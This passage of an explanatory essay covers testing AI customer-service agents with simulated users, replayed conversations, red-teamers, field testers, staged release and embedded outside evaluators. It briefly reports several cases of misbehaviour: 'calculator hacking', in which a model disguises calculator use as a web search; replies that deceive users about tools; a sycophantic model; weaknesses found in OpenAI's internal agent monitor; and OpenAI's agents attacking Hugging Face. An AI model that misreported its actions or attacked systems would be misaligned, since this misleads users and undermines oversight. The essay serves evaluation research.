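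A simulator can also hide differences between groups of users. The agent in Seshadri and colleagues' study succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of AAVE. The gap was about 8 points among participants under 35 and nearly 19 among those aged 55 or over, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in the older group. The overall difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because they recruited only white speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of AAVE, the study can't show how much of the difference was due to dialect itself.

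The simulated users also matched AAVE speakers less closely. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Among young adults, the simulation matched Indian participants as poorly as it matched AAVE speakers. However, the agent's success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were similar, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

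### Polite customers who know their order numbers

The simulated users in Seshadri's study wrote roughly as much as people did, but they asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their messages, compared with 9.8 per cent for people. They used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 per cent of their messages, compared with 19.9 per cent for people.

Complete information makes an agent's work easier, though good manners may not help much. Zhou, Sun and colleagues give an example of a simulated customer who opens with her full name, email address, order number and order date. A real customer might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", and the agent would have to find out which Sarah. Simulated users also complained less and were more likely to politely try another approach when something went wrong. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for agents.

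Testing with simulated users may also lead a company to fix the wrong things. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. The user was the main cause of 62.2 per cent of the failures with people.

Some of these "user failures" would not happen outside a study. If a participant is told to exchange two items and forgets one, the software records a failure, but a real customer who asks to exchange one item presumably wants to exchange only that one. People playing customers are therefore not a perfect standard either, and the agent might have done better with real customers.

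The software's success ratings are doubtful too. In the larger study, participants said the agent had completed their task in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the software had marked as failures, and in about 67 per cent of those it had marked as successes. The software's ratings were therefore almost unrelated to the participants' opinions. The software wasn't necessarily wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order, but a shop needs to decide whether to measure if the task was done correctly or if the customer thinks it was.

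### Why sounding human is not enough

One way to check a simulated user is to ask people whether it sounds human. For *VISTA*, Lu and colleagues built three versions of a simulated user. One worked through the website, one called software tools directly, and a hybrid did both. Two graduate students rated the messages from 1 to 3 for human-likeness, and the hybrid scored highest with a shopping agent (2.04) and with an agent that helped students (2.26). Four other raters then read messages from the simulators and from real customers. They mistook the hybrid for a person more often than they did the other two versions.

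These ratings show that the messages were fairly convincing, but an agent's success depends more on what the messages contain. In one example from *VISTA*, the hybrid gave a shopping agent only an order number. The agent couldn't find the order and didn't ask for other details. The version that worked through the website volunteered more information about its account, and the agent completed the return. A reader might find both customers believable, but the agent's failure appeared only with the hybrid.

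With the student agent, the website version sounded slightly more human than the tools-only version (2.18 compared with 2.10) but exposed fewer distinct failures (24 compared with 30). Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly estimate how well an agent will do in real use.

A simulator can also predict outcomes fairly well without sounding human. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, GPT-4o wrote very differently from people, and only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of theirs. But across groups of tasks, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points. This was the smallest difference in the paper's main table, and not much larger than the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. GPT-5.1 reacted to setbacks much more realistically than GPT-4o, but the agent's success rate with it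 differed from the rate with people by an average of 17.2 points.

That is encouraging for simulation, although averages over groups of tasks can hide errors on individual tasks. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index that combined behaviour, success rates and opinions of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

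Better instructions don't reliably solve the problem. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to avoid the habits they had identified, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues limited their simulator's politeness, which made it a better stand-in for AAVE speakers and a slightly worse one for speakers of Standard American English. They also gave it local names and home cities, which reduced the average gap by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria.

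### A customer who finds everything perfect

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like websites, games and images. For each session, they compiled a profile of the user's goal, requirements, writing style and standards. A simulated user with this profile then worked with a different agent, starting from the person's original request.

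They argue that a good simulator should rank agents as real users do, produce groups of simulated users that behave like groups of real ones, and keep each simulated user to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. A simulator can do one of these well and fail at another. For example, a group of simulated users may make the right number of complaints while many of its members pursue the wrong goals.

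The researchers then introduced ten defects into their simulator to test whether existing measures would detect them. For instance, they changed the user's goal or told the simulated user to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of measures, including *VISTA*'s, each detected five or six of the ten defects. Some gave higher scores to the simulated users that approved broken work. The new measures detected all ten, but the same researchers chose the defects, and a defect counted as detected if any one measure detected it.

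One of their examples involved no deliberate damage. A person had asked for a package for a YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. In the simulated sessions, two agents found that their image tool wasn't working. One drew the logo and banner with code and delivered them as files. The other delivered no images, only prompts that the user could paste into another image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect", so a company that judged agents by the satisfaction of its simulated customers would rate these two equally.

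Other departures from the original session are harder to judge. Another person chose to make videos about alternate history, while his simulated counterpart chose internet mysteries. The researchers' measure classed this as a major change of goal, but *VISTA*'s gave it the highest score for consistency. The real person had picked one of the original agent's suggestions, so if the new agent suggested different topics, he might well have chosen a different one too.

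### Replaying real conversations

A company can keep customers' real messages and replace only the agent's reply, so it doesn't have to invent what a customer would say. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies as its forecast for the new model, then measures the share again after release to see how accurate the forecast was.

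OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, which would mean a forecast of at most 15 in 100,000 if the true rate was 10. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also compares replay with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases where a rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times, which is hardly better than chance.

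This is some of the most direct evidence that a test designed to cause failures can be a poor guide to what ordinary users will experience. But it comes from only 13 cases, and for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than the simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was usually more accurate where rates had changed considerably.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the test software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. With perfectly realistic software, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

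The main weakness of replay is that a recorded user can't respond to the new model. Suppose the shop's old agent asked a customer for a photo of her boots, and she sent one. If the new agent asks when she bought them instead, the record contains no answer. OpenAI therefore tests only one reply per conversation. Even that reply continues a conversation with the old model, which the new model may have handled differently from the start. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its forecasts in early experiments. This is reassuring for misbehaviour that shows up in a single reply, but less so for a refund that goes wrong over five messages.

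A new product also has no conversations to replay, and an old product's records can be incomplete. OpenAI's study left out business customers, people who didn't let their data be used to improve models, and conversations with attached files. If the shop did the same, it would leave out the customers who send photos of their boots.

Agents pose an extra problem because replaying a session with the real tools would repeat its actions, such as paying a refund. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with a coding agent, it therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones usually succeeded. Once the simulated tools had access to the original files and examples of earlier results, that model did little better than guessing. Employees were the right people to sample because OpenAI wanted to predict how a new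 agent would behave when employees used it.

Outside researchers generally can't see a company's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether these researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations, so public data are less useful for forecasting but still informative.

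### Ranking agents

A simulator that raises every agent's success rate by ten points will still rank them correctly, but a simulator may help some agents more than others. For example, one refund agent might ask for missing order numbers while another guesses. If simulated customers always provide the number, both agents might succeed 75 per cent of the time. With real customers, the first might still succeed 75 per cent of the time and the second only 55.

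Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared how simulated and real users ranked nine agents, which make 36 pairs. Their results imply that the best of six simulators put 30 of these pairs in the same order as real users did, while guessing would get about 18 right. The simulator with the highest overall score for realism and usefulness got only 26 right. The real users' ranking was also approximate, because a language model had inferred their satisfaction from their messages.

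Simulated users are therefore useful for discarding clearly weaker agents, but not for choosing between two that perform similarly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. The number of conversations needed depends on the difference between the agents' success rates. The shop would need about 85 human conversations with each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 55 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need nearly 1,400 with each to detect a difference between 70 and 65 per cent.

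### Estimating a failure rate

Simulated users alone can't establish how often an agent will fail with real ones. The evidence above includes errors in both directions, and only tests with people could show how large they were. Similarly, Petersson claims that the Vending-Bench simulation would predict the results of an unannounced machine better than an office trial did, but checking this would require installing such a machine.

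With some human conversations, the shop can correct the simulated rate:

estimated rate = simulated rate on all requests + (human rate − simulated rate on the shared requests)

Suppose the agent fails in 22 per cent of 5,000 simulated conversations. The shop then has real customers make 200 of the same requests. The agent fails in 36 per cent of these, compared with 24 per cent when simulated users made them. The estimated failure rate with real customers is 22 + (36 − 24), or 34 per cent.

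The correction is useful only if the agent tends to fail on the same requests with simulated users as with humans. If the correlation between the two sets of results is below about 0.5, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the 200 human conversations alone. Those 200 conversations also have to be a random sample of what customers ask for. If the shop's staff play the customers, the corrected estimate will reflect how the agent performs with staff.

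For an existing product, replay is a better starting point because it uses real requests. The shop would still need to compare its forecasts with what happens after release and follow some complete conversations to find failures that depend on how customers respond.

### Finding new kinds of failure

Simulated users need the least validation when the aim is to find failures. If a simulated customer gets the agent to refund the wrong boots, the shop only has to confirm that the agent really made the mistake, that a person could have sent those messages, and that an unrealistic simulated tool didn't cause the failure.

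In *VISTA*, 100 conversations between the hybrid simulated user and the shopping agent revealed 79 distinct failures, but a language model counted them, and someone should check its list. Replay can uncover new failures too. Williams and colleagues found that replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. However, replay badly underestimated how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4.

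Thousands of conversations with one simulator can share the same blind spots, just as thousands with one colleague can. In Bean's study, nearly all the simulated patients given the same symptoms made the same choice. If a simulator always mentions its order number, running it longer won't show what the agent does without one. Using several different models may help, as long as they don't all have the same habit.

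To estimate how much the simulated users miss, the shop could have people test the agent after the simulated users finish. If the people find 40 kinds of failure and the simulated users had already found 30 of them, the simulation covers about three quarters of what these people can find. The people should include both customers and skilled attackers, since the failures that simulated users miss may differ between the two groups.

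Replay is also unlikely to find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still recommends red-teaming for serious failures rarer than that.

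## How should a test be staffed and reported?

Finding failures and estimating a failure rate call for different testers, so a company can test the same version of its agent in separate tests, or arms, each with its own testers, instructions and results.

### Three arms for the refund agent

The shoe shop could start by choosing customers at random from everyone waiting for a refund and inviting them to use the new agent, while a member of staff checks each decision before it takes effect. These customers have made a real purchase, may only half remember when they ordered, and want their money back. Some will decline the invitation, and the shop should record how many, because people who dislike chatbots may also be the ones the agent serves badly.

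For the bargaining arm, the shop recruits people and tells them to get the best deal they can. They may bend the rules but not forge anything. Letting them keep part of what they win gives them a reason to persist. The shop lets them give up whenever they want and counts their messages, since it needs to know how long people bargain as well as how often they succeed.

The attack arm might consist of 20 people with experience of breaking AI systems. Each gets 16 hours and only the tools that a customer could have. The shop pays them for their time, adds a bonus for finding serious or new failures, and reports how many people succeeded within one, four and 16 hours. If nobody succeeds, the shop can report that 20 people with this experience failed in 16 hours each, but not that the agent is secure, because somebody else may spend a month on it.

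Every arm should use the same version of the agent, with no repairs until all the arms have finished. The people who rate the conversations should use the same definition of failure and shouldn't know which arm a conversation came from.

Results should be reported separately for each group of testers, because a combined failure rate depends on how many of each the shop hired. Suppose the agent fails in 3 of 1,500 conversations with customers, 15 of 300 with bargainers and 80 of 200 with attackers. The combined rate is 98 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 4.9 per cent. If the shop had hired twice as many attackers, the rate would have been 8.1 per cent with the same agent. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real use would correct this, but only if the shop has kept each group's results apart. The failures may also need different repairs. The agent may need to ask customers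 for missing details, while the attackers' success suggests that it shouldn't pay large refunds without a person's approval.

### Three arms in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a similar design in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Under the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing would use prepared prompts to confirm what an application could do, red-teaming would put it under stress, and field testing would show how people use it in ordinary life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

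The applications were chatbots and didn't take actions as an agent does. The three scenarios were describing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals around someone's diet, and planning a trip. NIST (2025) published the instructions for each arm. Red-teamers had to "break" the application's rules, for example by getting a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. Field testers had to plan a meal that suited their own diet and keep chatting until they had what they needed.

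*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed one application for each scenario. It converted questionnaires from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, and experts' ratings of 196 sessions, into scores from 0 to 10 for the risk that an application wouldn't do its job properly. The scores are not failure rates, and NIST warns against comparing applications because each had a different task.

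| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score in a different arm. The meal planner did badly on the prepared prompts and much better with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed problems the experts noticed, that the model may struggle with single automated prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The published prompts make the last explanation quite plausible. All eight of NIST's prompts were about the same meal, hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget.

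The TV guide did worst with field testers. Their typical rating was in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but the best possible for not revealing spoilers. Perhaps it told them too little in order to avoid spoilers. Experts who looked only for broken rules gave all three applications worse scores when red-teamers used them than when field testers did, so red-teamers did find more violations. But they were less useful for showing that the TV guide was a mediocre product.

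The overall score is the highest of the three. This is cautious, but the meal planner's field-testing score could rise from 2.80 to 6.29 without changing its overall score. Greenberg and colleagues show the separate scores underneath, which avoids the problem for readers who look at them.

Field testing, the part of ARIA meant to represent users, was its weakest. The programme had announced "large-scale field testing", according to ML Strategies, and NIST hoped it would show how often an application helped or harmed people, and which people. But the field test had only nineteen testers, too few to show this. Even if none of them had been harmed, the true share of users harmed could still have been about 15 per cent.

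### Releasing the agent in stages

A company can get many more real users through staged release: it gives the agent to a small share of its customers, watches the results, and then gradually includes more. The table uses the earlier invented figures for the refund agent, from before the shop made the agent more suspicious.

| Conversations in the stage | Chance of at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 | Same for once in 10,000 | Expected wrong decisions | Expected loss |
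|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | 1 | $250 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 11 | $2,500 |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 114 | $25,000 |

To find rarer failures, the shop has to expose more people to the common ones. It can reduce the harm by sending every refund above $100 to staff. But then nobody has much reason to attempt a $2,000 fraud, so a month with few problems under this limit is weak evidence about what will happen when the shop removes it.

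Comparing two versions takes even more conversations. The shop's fix doubled the failure rate with ordinary customers from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The shop would need about 11,700 ordinary conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a stage of 3,000 conversations, it would probably not detect the increase.

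The shop also has to notice the failures. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may shop elsewhere without complaining, so staff should read a random sample of conversations as well as the complaints. They should also contact some customers a few weeks later to ask whether the money arrived, because a three-day stage is too short to show that a refund never came. What the shop measures matters too, since OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic model used real users and still gave the wrong answer.

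If the shop asks for volunteers, it will get early adopters, who are unusual customers. They probably like new technology, forgive its mistakes and know how to phrase a request. Some will have joined to see whether they can break the agent. Choosing customers at random avoids most of this, although those who dislike the agent can still ask for a person. Random selection doesn't help with changes over time, since a trick that spreads online in the sixth month won't appear in the first.

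### What a report should state

Feffer and colleagues found no agreement among companies and researchers about the scope, structure or assessment of AI red-teaming, and offered a list of questions for organisers to answer. For judging whether testers represent users, a report needs to include at least the following:

- who the testers were, how the organisers found them, and how many declined or dropped out
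- their instructions, word for word, and what they could earn
- the hours they spent and the number of attempts they made, including the unsuccessful ones, and whether a few people made most of them
- whether testers could talk to one another or copy each other's tricks
- which version they tested, with which tools and safeguards, and whether anyone changed it during the test
- what counted as a failure and who decided
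- the people, requests and period to which any failure rate applies.

ARIA's documents report instructions and definitions well. NIST counted it as a violation when an application gave out forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so an application couldn't get a perfect score by refusing everything. But the number of red-teamers is unclear. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. Greenberg and colleagues count 51 red-teamers. Neither paper explains what happened to the rest, and people who drop out of a contest may differ from those who stay.

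NIST asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Its table of scores uses only the number that worked, converted to the ten-point scale, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. After calibration, the experts' decisions totalled 49 violations and 218 cases without one, a violation rate of 18 per cent. The report doesn't break these totals down by arm, so readers can't calculate separate failure rates for groups such as field testers and red-teamers.

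Reports on new models often describe a different kind of test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) first discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the text. It then lists what OpenAI provided, including the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. Readers need these details to judge METR's access and independence. But the test population is a set of software tasks, so we can't infer from the results how the model would treat a customer who writes "they leak, what now".

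Some tests never produce a public report. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at an ARIA event in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the results remained unpublished.

### Promises and laws about outside testers

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things their developers hadn't intended, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They and four other companies also signed a White House document committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the commitment is voluntary.

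By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

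OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their work. Critics replied that the assessors were getting much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the assessments, for which no standards exist yet.

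Apollo's publishing terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than this criticism might suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and can't establish independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

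Outsiders can publish conclusions that an employee might hesitate to write down. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR criticised a survey about use of the model for its sample size and the framing of its questions. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

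The companies still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic funds the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

These evaluators wouldn't resemble users even if they were fully independent. They are a small number of specialists who look mostly for rare, serious failures. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and on use inside the company, so the relevant users are its own staff. At Anthropic, METR has no access to customer data, so it would have to rely on the company's account of what people ask Claude to do and couldn't check whether a test matched that use.

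The new laws and codes don't fill this gap. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026 and effective from January 2027, requires the largest developers of advanced models to pay for an independent audit every year from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require this. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. Developers must also state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A company whose testers were ten engineers from one office could still pass the audit if it met the law's requirements.

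The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. As summarised in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an appendix requires these companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. A policy group called interface had recommended allowing exemptions only after a four-week search for an evaluator.

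The "similarly safe" exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark results. Such results are risky evidence about users, since the models' exam scores in Bean's medical study didn't predict how well people would do when using them.

### Cost, secrecy, privacy and delay

Recruiting customers costs much more than asking colleagues, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people require a substantial investment. A small company can save money by matching the test to what it wants to claim. If the shop only wants to find failures, it can skip recruiting a large group of customers. If it wants to state a failure rate, it can collect many of the conversations it needs during a staged release, when customers would be asking for refunds anyway.

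Companies worry that detailed reports will leak trade secrets or teach attackers new methods. That worry justifies withholding the text of an attack that still works, and perhaps some details of the safeguards, but not how many people took part, how the company recruited them or how long they spent. An outside evaluator that has to leave something out can at least say what kind of information is missing and how that affects its conclusions, as Apollo may do at OpenAI.

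Privacy is a harder problem, because a company can't learn what its customers want without looking at what they write. People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse, and someone with an embarrassing problem is especially likely to refuse. The shop could have a few trained staff read a random sample with names and order numbers removed, and give an outside evaluator only the totals. The evaluator could still check how the staff drew and rated the sample. This check is weaker than reading the conversations, but much better than accepting the totals on trust.

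Testing also delays a release, and a competitor may release first. Running the arms at the same time shortens the delay, as does starting them before the software is finished, when repairs are cheaper than in the last-minute tests that Ren's interviewees described. Otherwise the company can release the agent with narrow powers, such as refunds of up to $20, and extend them as evidence arrives. The outside researchers who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had only six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) A company that allows so little time should expect a report with large gaps, and the report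 should state how many days the work was given.
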